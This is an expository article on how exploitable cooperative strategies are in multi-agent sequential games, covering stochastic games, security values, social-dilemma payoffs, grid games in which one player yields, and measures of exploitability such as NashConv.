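# Exploitability of Cooperative Strategies in Multi-Agent Sequential Games

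## Sequential games, cooperation and what a player can guarantee

In a sequential game, players act over many steps, and what they do at one step changes the situation they face at the next. Researchers use such games to model pricing, fisheries, road traffic and other situations in which people, firms or machines partly share an interest and partly compete. To cooperate, a player often has to give up some of its own reward so that the other player can reach its goal, for example by waiting, taking a longer route or leaving a resource alone. If the other player later does the same, both can end up better off than if neither had yielded, but if it doesn't, the first player has given up reward and received nothing in return.

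A cooperative strategy is exploitable when an opponent can bring about that second outcome. The natural baseline for measuring how bad that outcome can get is the cooperator's security value, the payoff it could have guaranteed itself without anyone's help.

### The parts of a stochastic game

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the standard model in 1953 under the name "stochastic games". Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Machine-learning researchers often say "Markov game" instead. For two players it has five parts:

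- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment (where everyone stands, what is left to take);
- a set of actions for each player (the two choose at the same time, and the pair of choices is the joint action);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function for each player, which depends on the state and the joint action;
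- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Player *i*'s payoff from a starting state s₀ is the expected sum of its rewards, each shrunk by γ once for every step of delay:

Vᵢ(s₀) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

When γ is 0, only the current step's reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as current ones. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman interpret γ as the probability that play continues after each step. With their value of 0.95, a round lasts 20 steps on average.

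A one-shot payoff table is the special case with a single state. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell gives their full payoffs. With even one more state, the table can be misleading. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* describes a game with a rich state and a poor one. In both, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff to give the other a benefit, which is larger in the rich state. Under one transition rule, the players are in the rich state at the next step only if both have just cooperated.

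Suppose the benefit is 3 in the rich state and 1.5 in the poor one. Within either state taken alone, defecting always earns more, because it saves the cost of 1 and changes nothing else. But suppose the game starts in the rich state, against someone who always cooperates. Cooperating earns 3 − 1 = 2 at every step. Defecting earns 3 once and then moves both players to the poor state, where the defector can keep defecting for 1.5 a step or cooperate once for 0.5 to return to the rich state. If γ is above two thirds, both options are worse than always cooperating.

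### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy, or strategy, is a rule for how to act in every situation of the game. It may involve randomness, such as going left half the time. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. Others also depend on the opponent's earlier moves, which lets a player reward or punish the opponent for them.

A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most against the other player's fixed policy. In the two-state game, the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to cooperate if the player is patient and to defect if the player is impatient.

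A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley proved an equilibrium exists in stochastic games between two players with exactly opposed interests, and that Fink later extended the result to any number of players with any mix of interests.

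An equilibrium describes what happens when every player follows it, but it need not guarantee a player's payoff if an opponent does something else. In an example of Nash's, two players each choose one of two options. If they match, each gets 1; if they don't, each loses 10. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. But if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, both players choose by tossing a coin. A player who does this gets only −4.5 on average, but gets that average whatever the other player does.

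### Computing a security value

That −4.5 is each player's security value: the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself against every possible opponent. In symbols it is

vᵢ = max over own policies of ( min over the other's policies of Vᵢ )

and textbooks also call it the maximin value or safety level. (In two-player games it equals the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold this one.)

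Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, work through a penalty kick. The numbers are the kicker's chances of scoring:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Kick right | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A kicker who always shoots left can guarantee only a 0.6 chance of a goal, and one who always shoots right only 0.7. If the kicker shoots left with probability *p*, the chance of a goal is 0.6*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.3*p* against a dive to the left and 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p* against a dive to the right. The first falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at *p* = 0.5. Both are then 0.75, and even a goalkeeper who knows the kicker's habits cannot push the average below that. If the goalkeeper dives left a quarter of the time, the kicker cannot do better than 0.75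 either.

The same principle applies to games with many states, but the computation takes longer. We treat the opponent as if their only aim were to minimize player *i*'s rewards, which makes the game zero-sum. Shapley's method, value iteration, then starts with a guess at each state's value. For each state, it builds a small table from the immediate reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state, solves the table as in the penalty example, and replaces the guess with the answer. Repeating this brings the guesses arbitrarily close to the true security values. Munoz de Cote and Littman note that the running time grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − γ), the desired precision and the size of the largest reward.

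The security value of the two-state game is 0, because a player who always defects never earns less than 0 and an opponent who always defects never allows more. An unconditional cooperator earns −1 at every step against that opponent. The same policy does very well against a patient, self-interested partner, but it earns less than the security value against an impatient or hostile one.

The security value is a pessimistic standard because it is calculated as if the opponent cared only about doing harm. In many games, the opponent could hold a player to this value only by hurting itself, which an opponent pursuing its own goal may never do. A guarantee must still cover an opponent that would hurt itself to do harm, because the player cannot know the opponent's motives in advance.

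### Reward, sucker, temptation, punishment

Four payoffs describe the simplest conflicts between cooperating and pressing ahead. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

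1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players reasons to defect. Greed (T > R) is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear (P > S) is the wish not to be the only one cooperating. Greed alone gives the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the worst result comes when neither swerves. Fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear.

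Leibo and colleagues illustrate the three games with the same four numbers in different places, which makes the games easy to compare. The last two columns follow from those numbers.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect | Security value | Move that secures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear | 1 | defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | fear | 1 | defect |
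| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed | 1 | cooperate |

The security value is 1 in all three games, but in Chicken a player secures it by swerving, since a driver who always swerves gets at least 1 and one who never swerves risks 0. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) says that perfect safety would require only defection. This is right for the two games it tests, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but wrong for Chicken. A player who always swerves in Chicken lets the opponent collect 4 every time. That may be unfair, and the swerving player gets less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but it never gets less than it could have guaranteed.

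The payoffs need not be the same for both players. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so the exploiter has the worse raw score. It makes more sense to compare each player's result with the results available to that same player, and the security value is one benchmark for this.

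### Cooperation belongs to the whole policy

In a payoff table, one of the moves is already labelled "cooperate", but a game with many steps rarely has such a move. In the two video-game-like worlds that Leibo and colleagues built, a player can step in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. A player that stands still may be waiting for a partner, blocking the partner's path or doing nothing in particular, and an observer can tell which only from the rest of the player's behaviour.

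They solved this by classifying whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a stochastic game together with two separate sets of policies, cooperative and defecting, whose long-run payoffs meet the four conditions above from at least one state. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, the researcher has to choose a measure of behaviour and two cut-off points, and policies that fall between them belong to neither set. Demir and colleagues and *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still use this definition. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a version for any number of players.

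In the first of the two worlds, Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a while, and they can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice drops out for a set time, and the shooter gains only time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often a policy fired the beam. They took peaceful policies from agents that had learned where apples were plentiful, and aggressive ones from agents that had learned where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They then paired the policies in every combination and averaged the scores to estimate R, S, T and P. When the result was a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive players alternately knock each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

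In the second world, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. All three dilemmas appeared, depending on the settings. The wolves cooperated in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it.

The exercise also showed that a payoff table omits much of what affects whether agents defect. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming at a rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. Giving more weight to the future had the opposite effect in the two-state game, where the harm from defecting came later, whereas in Gathering the benefit of knocking out a rival comes later.

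A table estimated in this way covers only the policies that researchers happened to match. Its P is what two typical defectors earn against each other, and the true security value of the game may be higher or lower. Its S is what a cooperator earns against a typical defector, and the cooperator may earn less against an opponent that deliberately looks for its weaknesses.

### Where chess and poker stop being a guide

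Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, every Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives each player its security value, and the strategies that guarantee that value are the equilibrium strategies. Any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the problem in Nash's matching game cannot arise. A player can therefore compute one such strategy in advance and use it against a stranger, whose mistakes may raise the player's expected payoff but cannot lower it below the security value.

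Most dealings between people are what the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* calls mixed-motive, with interests that overlap in part, and in these there is no single answer to how to play. Playing for the security value in a social dilemma gives up the gains from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who do this earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. The opposite policy, which Munoz de Cote and Littman call a "friend" strategy, assumes that the other player is trying to help. It suits games in which the players want the same thing, but they warn that it can do very badly elsewhere. Equilibrium does not settle the choice, since the Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect. Tennenholtz objects more generally in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that equilibrium analysis gives the individual agent no guarantee,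 though he also finds several classical computer-science settings in which a safety-level strategy guarantees as much as a Nash equilibrium would yield.

In a zero-sum game, one number measures exploitation because the victim's loss equals the opponent's gain. In other games, the two can differ. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above defects against a cooperating partner, the partner loses 3 and the defector gains 1. In the Stag Hunt, the partner loses 4 and the defector loses 1.

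## How yielding is exploited by an opponent who heads straight for its goal

The payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma gives the cost of cooperating with a defector, but it doesn't show how that cost comes about. A small grid game makes each step visible. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, used it to study how people decide whether to work with or against each other. They took the rules from the grid games of Munoz de Cote and Littman and made the goals worth less:

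- At every step, the two players choose at the same time whether to move to a neighbouring square or stand still.
- Each attempt to move costs 1 point, even if it fails. Standing still is free.
- A player who reaches a goal of its own colour gets 10 points, and the round ends at once for both players.
- Two players cannot share a square. If both try to enter the same one, chance decides who gets in, and both pay for the attempt.

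The round ends as soon as one player reaches a goal, so both players can collect 10 points only if they reach their goals at the same step. Each player can reach a goal in two moves through the middle of the grid or three along the side. A player who takes the side route yields by using an extra move so that the other player can score too.

If both players take the side routes, each loses 1 point per step for three steps and gains 10 points at the third, finishing with 10 − 3 = 7.

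Suppose yellow takes the side route and blue goes through the middle. At the first step, blue enters the middle square while yellow moves outwards. At the second step, blue enters its goal and ends the round with 10 − 2 = 8, before yellow reaches its own goal. The paper's payoff table lists −1 for yellow, the penalty for a single move. If yellow also moves at the second step, its payoff under the rules is −2.

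If both go for the middle, they try to enter the same square and each pays 1 point. The one who gets in scores at the next step and finishes with 8. The table gives each player an average of 4, which is half of 8 and leaves out the loser's wasted move. Counting that move lowers the average to 3.5. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the grid as only "conceptually related" to their table, so small differences of this kind are no surprise. The table reads (blue's payoff first):

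| | Yellow takes the side | Yellow takes the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue takes the side | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
| Blue takes the middle | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking the middle guarantees a player at least 4 points, which is the security value. A player who yields to an opponent in the middle finishes 5 points below that value.

### One point gained, eight lost

When blue cuts through the middle against a yielding partner, it scores 8 instead of 7, while yellow scores −1 instead of 7. Blue gains 1 point because it makes one fewer move. Yellow loses 8 points because it misses a 10-point goal and recovers only 2 points by making two fewer moves. The two players' total falls from 14 to 7.

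*Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines the "temptation" of a game as the extra payoff a player gets by best-responding to a partner's cooperative plan instead of following the plan too. In this game, the temptation is 1. Temptation measures how strongly a game favours competing in the short run, but it leaves out the partner's loss, so a game with little temptation can still be dangerous for a cooperator.

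The size of the loss also determines how reliable a partner must be for yielding to be worthwhile. If the partner takes the side route in a fraction *p* of the rounds, a player who always yields averages 7*p* − (1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 1. This exceeds the security value of 4 only when *p* is above 5/8.

Blue can also earn its 8 points without hurting yellow. After entering the middle, it can stand still for one step and then enter its goal just as yellow reaches the side goal. Standing still loses no points, so under the rules blue still gets 8 and yellow gets 7. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis includes this exact choice between waiting in the middle and going on. Blue gains no points by hurrying unless delay is penalized.

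In Munoz de Cote and Littman's version of the game, a player benefits from hurrying because each step carries a 5% chance that the round stops before anyone collects the 100 points for reaching a goal. A player who takes the middle and waits has an expected score of 89.3, and its partner on the side route has one of 88.3. By the same accounting, going straight on would earn the player 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 94 and leave the partner with about −2. Hurrying therefore gains the player about 5 points and loses the partner about 90.

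Other grid games give less lopsided results. In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), two players earn 2 each while both stand in a cooperation zone. If one moves to its own defection zone, it gets 3 and the player left behind gets 0.5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) puts two players at opposite ends of a line. For each square a player advances towards the other's end, its reward per step rises by 1 and the other's falls by 2. In the game of Coins, a player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates the average payoffs per step assuming that somebody always picks up a coin.

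| Game | Each player's payoff if both cooperate | Opponent's payoff if it alone defects | Cooperator's payoff then | Opponent's gain | Cooperator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side routes and middle | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 8 |
| Two ends of a line (one square's advance) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperation zone | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coins | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows points per round and the others show points per step, so only the ratio of gain to loss can be compared between games. Exploitation in Coins only moves reward from one player to the other, but in the side-route game it reduces the total reward, because the opponent can end the round after the yielder has started losing points on the longer route but before it has gained any from it. If the round continued after the first player reached its goal, yellow would reach its own goal and get 7 points whatever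 blue did.

### When one player has to go around

In another of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' grids, the players cannot share the burden equally within a round, because one has to walk around the other. Players lose points for moving but not for waiting. The player that walks around makes three moves and earns 7, while the other makes one move, waits and earns 9. Their total is 16 whichever player walks around.

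A player who always goes around therefore gets 2 points less than its partner in each round, but it still reaches its goal. Yellow fares much worse in the side-route game. If the players took turns going around, each would average 8, but a player who always insists on the short way may get 9 every time.

The walker still gets its 7 points only if the other player, which makes only one move, stands still for the rest of the three steps the walker needs. If the other player scores early, the round ends and the walker has lost points for its moves without reaching a goal. A player that goes around can therefore lose either a fair share of the reward or all of it, depending on what the other player does next.

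### The cooperative planner

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define cooperation by the way a player plans its moves. Their cooperative planner imagines a single agent that controls both players and tries to maximise a weighted group reward:

U_G = *w* U₁ + (1 − *w*) U₂

U₁ and U₂ are the players' own rewards, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. At *w* = 0.5, both rewards count equally. The planner then works in three steps.

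1. It calculates the value of every pair of moves (a₁, a₂) in every situation s. This is the expected group reward at this step plus the discounted value of the best pair of moves at the next:

   Q_G(s, a₁, a₂) = E[ U_G + γ max Q_G(s′, a₁′, a₂′) ]

   where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over both players' next moves.
2. It gives each pair of moves a probability proportional to exp(β Q_G). A larger β makes the planner more likely to choose the best pair. The paper uses β = 4 and γ = 0.9.
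3. A real player controls only itself, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given move of its own, and picks its move accordingly.

When the total reward is the same whoever yields, the weight *w* determines who does. In the go-around game, the group reward is 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 2*w* if player 1 goes around and 7 + 2*w* if player 2 does. These rewards are equal at *w* = 0.5, so an impartial planner has no preference. The planner sends player 2 around if *w* is above 0.5 and player 1 if it is below. If each player believes it deserves the larger weight, each expects the other to go around.

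In the side-route game, the planner's group reward is highest when both players score, for almost any weight *w*. If both use the side routes, the group reward is 7 regardless of *w*. If only player 1 scores, it is 8*w* − (1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 1, which exceeds 7 only when *w* is above 8/9.

The planner's weakness is that in step 1 it maximizes over the partner's future moves as well as its own, so it values each situation as if the partner were about to do what is best for the group. Step 3 doesn't correct this, because the probabilities of the partner's moves also come from the joint plan, not from an estimate of what this particular partner is likely to do.

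A player with a group objective can also lose heavily when its partner does play its part. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) adds a third move, "sacrifice", to one side of a Prisoner's Dilemma. This move produces the highest total payoff and the worst payoff for the player who makes it. The experiment varied the weight that learning agents put on the social good. At low weights both defected, from 0.4 they cooperated, and at 0.9 the agent with the extra move chose to sacrifice. That agent lost because its objective favoured the sacrifice, whereas yellow in the side-route game expected 7 points and lost because it was wrong about blue.

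Learning agents can come to depend on their partners in the same way without explicit planning. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of social-dilemma games for training agents, produces cooperators by giving all agents one common reward and selfish agents by giving each its own. It also includes an intermediate scheme in which each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) trained agents with this kind of exchange, and one of them became a full-time cleaner that harvested no apples and whose only reward was a share of what the others harvested. If the others kept everything they picked, the same behaviour would earn it nothing.

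### The level-0 player

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simplest competitor, the "level-0" player, plans as though it were alone on the grid. Its values have the same form as the cooperative planner's, but they contain only its own rewards and its own moves:

Q₀(s, a) = E[ U + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) ]

A direct opponent takes the shortest way to its own goal and makes no concessions. With the paper's settings, the route through the middle is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 to it at the start, and the side route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. The exponential of β times this difference is the ratio of the two probabilities, so the opponent is over 900 times as likely to step towards the middle as towards the side. Waiting one step before going through the middle is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, so the opponent is also about 17 times as likely to go at once as to wait.

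Suppose the opponent that heads straight for its goal plays blue and an impartial cooperative planner plays yellow. Yellow rates two joint plans highly. In the first, both players take the side routes. In the second, one player takes the middle and waits while the other takes the side. Yellow rates the second plan slightly higher because it saves a move, but because it weights both players equally, its rating doesn't depend on who gets the middle. Yellow's first move can therefore be toward either the middle or the side.

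If yellow starts outwards, blue enters the middle. Yellow sees blue's new position and recalculates, but this doesn't help. If blue waits one step while yellow walks on, their remaining rewards average (0.9 × 9 + 7.1) / 2 = 7.6. If blue scores at once while yellow moves, they average (9 − 1) / 2 = 4. The joint plan therefore has blue wait, so yellow keeps walking. Blue enters its goal instead, and yellow finishes with −2.

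If yellow heads for the middle, the two collide. When blue wins the square, it scores at the next step, as before. When yellow wins it, yellow stands still so that blue can walk round to the side goal, but blue keeps trying to enter the occupied square, losing 1 point each time. Both probably remain stuck, with yellow one move from a goal.

In every case, yellow follows a plan that works well when both players follow it, but only yellow does. In their full model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues pair the cooperative planner with a layer that infers, after each round, which planner best fits the partner's moves. The player then chooses its own mode accordingly. This combination fitted people's play in these games better than either planner alone.

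### Why no malice is needed

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual warning that if an agent cooperates unconditionally, other rational agents will exploit it, reducing its welfare to increase their own. Yellow is exploited in the side-route game too, but this doesn't require a rational opponent that models its victim. The level-0 player has no representation of yellow, so it exploits yellow without wanting yellow to lose or knowing that yellow is giving way.

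A player who is merely cautious does the same harm to a yielding opponent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' "level-1" player assumes that the other is a level-0 player and chooses the best response. It expects competition for the middle, but it goes there anyway because doing so earns an average of 4, compared with −1 for taking the side. If the other player was yielding, the level-1 player exploits it by mistake.

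Yellow scores the same whether its opponent is indifferent, frightened or deliberately taking advantage. This matters for agents like those studied in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, which observe only their own rewards and have to resist exploitation using that information alone. Even good reason to believe that blue is harmless doesn't protect yellow, which needs some reason to expect that blue will wait or take the side.

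### Coordinating without giving anything up

Players sometimes have to coordinate their movements even when neither has to concede anything. In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) built a hallway three squares wide and five long. Two players start at opposite ends, and each player's goal is where the other starts. They have to pass on different rows, so at least one must leave the centre row. Participants earned a bonus only if both entered their goals at the same step.

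Stepping aside in the hallway does not count as yielding here, because the player who stays in the centre gets no larger bonus than the one who moves. A player who refuses to give way while the other gives way gains nothing in the hallway, can gain 1 point in the side-route game, and gains 2 points in the go-around game, scoring 9 instead of 7. In the hallway, a player who always takes the centre row even makes coordination easier, since its partner knows which row to avoid. If a player rushes ahead and enters its goal alone, the round ends and both players lose their bonuses.

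Hallway players can still do badly when each best-responds to what the other did last time. Ho and colleagues consider two such agents who have just passed each other, one in the centre row and one in the top row. The agent from the centre row expects the other at the top again, so it sees the centre and bottom rows as equally good. The agent from the top row expects the other in the centre again, so it sees the top and bottom rows as equally good. If each chooses at random between those two rows, they repeat the successful arrangement a quarter of the time, find another that works half of the time, and meet in the bottom row the remaining quarter.

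Nobody gains from that last outcome. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis has a separate measure for such losses, the "cost of autonomy". It is the payoff a player would expect if one agent controlled both players, minus the payoff it expects when each player carries out the cooperative plan separately. This cost can be high even when temptation is zero, and better coordination can remove it without any defence against exploitation.

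Many situations involve both coordination failure and exploitation. One of the thesis's social dilemmas resembles a four-way stop, where one player has to let the other pass. If both wait, neither makes progress, and if both go, they collide. The player who waits first yields and relies on the other to see that the way is free and then wait in turn, so that both can score. If the first player scores low, the two may have misunderstood each other, or the second may never have meant to wait. The second player's score helps to distinguish these explanations, since a failure to coordinate usually leaves both without a goal, while an opponent that heads straight for its goal collects its 10 points.

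## How exploitability is defined and estimated

An opponent who cuts through the middle of the side-route game gains 1 point and costs a yielding partner 8, so a single figure for "exploitability" has to leave one of these numbers out. The standard definition comes from two-player zero-sum games, where the two are always equal. Take one player's fixed policy π₁, let the opponent play a best response to it, and subtract the opponent's own security value from what it earns:

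exploitability of π₁ = b₂(π₁) − v₂*

Here b₂(π₁) is player 2's best-response payoff against π₁, and v₂* is player 2's security value. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formula in this form. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the same amount from player 1's side, as v₁* minus π₁'s payoff against a worst-case opponent.

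In the penalty kick, always shooting left guarantees only 60%, while the security value is 75%, so its exploitability is 15 percentage points. Always shooting right has an exploitability of 5 points, and mixing the two equally has an exploitability of zero.

Exploitability measures only the worst case. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the winning line.

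### Four measures once both players can gain

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent who earns the most may not do the most damage, and the size of a loss depends on the baseline, so the single measure splits into at least four. In the table below, V(π, σ) is the cooperator's payoff when it plays π and the opponent plays σ, and U(π, σ) is the opponent's payoff. The strategy σ* is the opponent's best response to π, v is the security value, and R is each player's payoff from mutual cooperation. The numbers are for a player who always takes the side route, using the payoffs 7, 8, 4 and −1.

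| Measure | Formula | Always taking the side |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall below the security value | v − min V(π, σ) | 4 − (−1) = 5 |
| Loss to a self-interested best responder | V(π, π) − V(π, σ*) | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| Loss relative to mutual cooperation | R − min V(π, σ) | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| Opponent's gain from deviating | U(π, σ*) − U(π, π) | 8 − 7 = 1 |

The shortfall measures how much worse a player could do against a complete stranger than if the player had played it safe. Game theorists call a policy ε-safe if its shortfall is at most ε. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that they defined this term only for two-player zero-sum games.

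The loss to a self-interested best responder is an agent's score in training minus its score against a partner that has learned the reply that is best for itself. This loss matters when an agent trained against copies of itself is about to be released among agents that learn for their own benefit.

The loss relative to mutual cooperation measures how much of the payoff from successful cooperation the player misses in the worst case, including any the player gave up voluntarily. The opponent's gain from deviating, called "temptation" in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis, measures how strong a reason others have to exploit the policy. If this gain is 0, two players who both use the policy are in equilibrium.

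The two losses of 8 are equal only because a best responder to this policy is also its worst opponent. A player who always takes the middle has no shortfall, loses nothing to a best responder and offers no gain from deviating, but it still ends up 3 points below mutual cooperation. The measures differ more in the three classic games, with the payoffs used earlier. Each row is for a player who always cooperates.

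| Game | Shortfall below security value | Loss to self-interested best responder | Loss relative to mutual cooperation | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side routes and middle | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, a self-interested partner who understands the policy cooperates, so the cooperator loses nothing. It loses 4 points if the partner is frightened or hostile. In Chicken, the cooperator loses 2 points against a best responder, but the shortfall is 0. Anyone who calls a policy "unexploitable" therefore has to specify which column they mean.

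*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a policy's vulnerability as its payoff with its training partners minus its lowest payoff against any opponents in a chosen set. If the set contains every possible opponent, the vulnerability of a player who always takes the side route is the loss relative to mutual cooperation. If it contains only self-interested best responders, vulnerability is the loss against such a responder. The choice of set depends on the researcher's assumptions about future opponents, but it makes those assumptions explicit.

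Ties between best responses can also make a strategy's exploitability ambiguous. On the grid, if yellow yields, scoring at once and waiting a step for yellow are both best responses for blue, so yellow's loss to a "self-interested best responder" is 9 or 0 depending on how blue breaks the tie. This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, where every best response leaves the victim with the same payoff.

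### Distance from equilibrium

Many papers report a single score for a set of policies, one policy per player. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for game research, calculates how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. The sum of these gains, called NashConv, is 0 exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games with a constant total payoff, half of NashConv is called exploitability, and *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses this measure. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026), Li and Huang prefer the largest single gain, which they call the best-response gap, because the sum can stay the same while one player's gain doubles.

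None of these scores measures the danger of cooperating. In the side-route game, two players who both take the middle have a NashConv of 0, the best possible score. Two players who both take the side have a NashConv of 2, because each could gain 1 point by switching. The calculation leaves out the 8 points that either could lose. If blue takes the middle while yellow takes the side, NashConv is 5, all of it from yellow, who could get 4 instead of −1 by switching to the middle.

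The equilibrium payoff is an equally poor baseline for a single policy. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) defines a strategy's exploitability as its player's equilibrium payoff minus its payoff against a best responder. This works in a two-player zero-sum game, but the Stag Hunt has two equilibria, which pay 4 and 1, so an unconditional cooperator's exploitability is 0 or −3, depending on the equilibrium chosen.

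With three players, a policy can be very vulnerable to opponents who deviate together, even if no opponent gains by deviating alone. In a game that MacQueen and Wright call Offense-Defense, player 0 either relaxes or defends, and players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out, and player 0 can safely relax. Neither attacker gains by switching to player 0 alone, because the other is still attacking it. This arrangement is an equilibrium with a NashConv of 0, but if both attackers switch to player 0 at once, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β.

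Li and Huang show how much a zero-sum guarantee weakens in such settings. They bound how far a poker program can raise the best-response gap by revising its strategy partway through a game. One term of the bound depends on how much the players' total payoff can vary. This term is 0 in poker without a house fee, where the total is fixed. In the side-route game, the total varies between 7 and 14, and the term is 7 for a revision of the whole round. Nobody in that game can gain more than 5 by switching to a best response, so the general form of the bound doesn't rule out any possible increase in the gap.

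### Computing a best response, or training one

All four measures need an opponent that plays well against a fixed policy. As Timbers and colleagues explain, fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem, because the fixed player behaves like any other part of the environment. If the game is small, a program can work backwards from the end to find the exploiter's best move in every situation.

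*NashDreamer* (2026) computes each player's exact best response in small games with hidden information. It first records what the trained network would do at every decision point, then searches the full game tree, weighting chance events by their true probabilities. For Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, Timbers and colleagues report that an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no computer could finish the calculation. The problem also becomes larger when a policy remembers and punishes earlier moves, because the exploiter's best move then depends on the history as well as the position.

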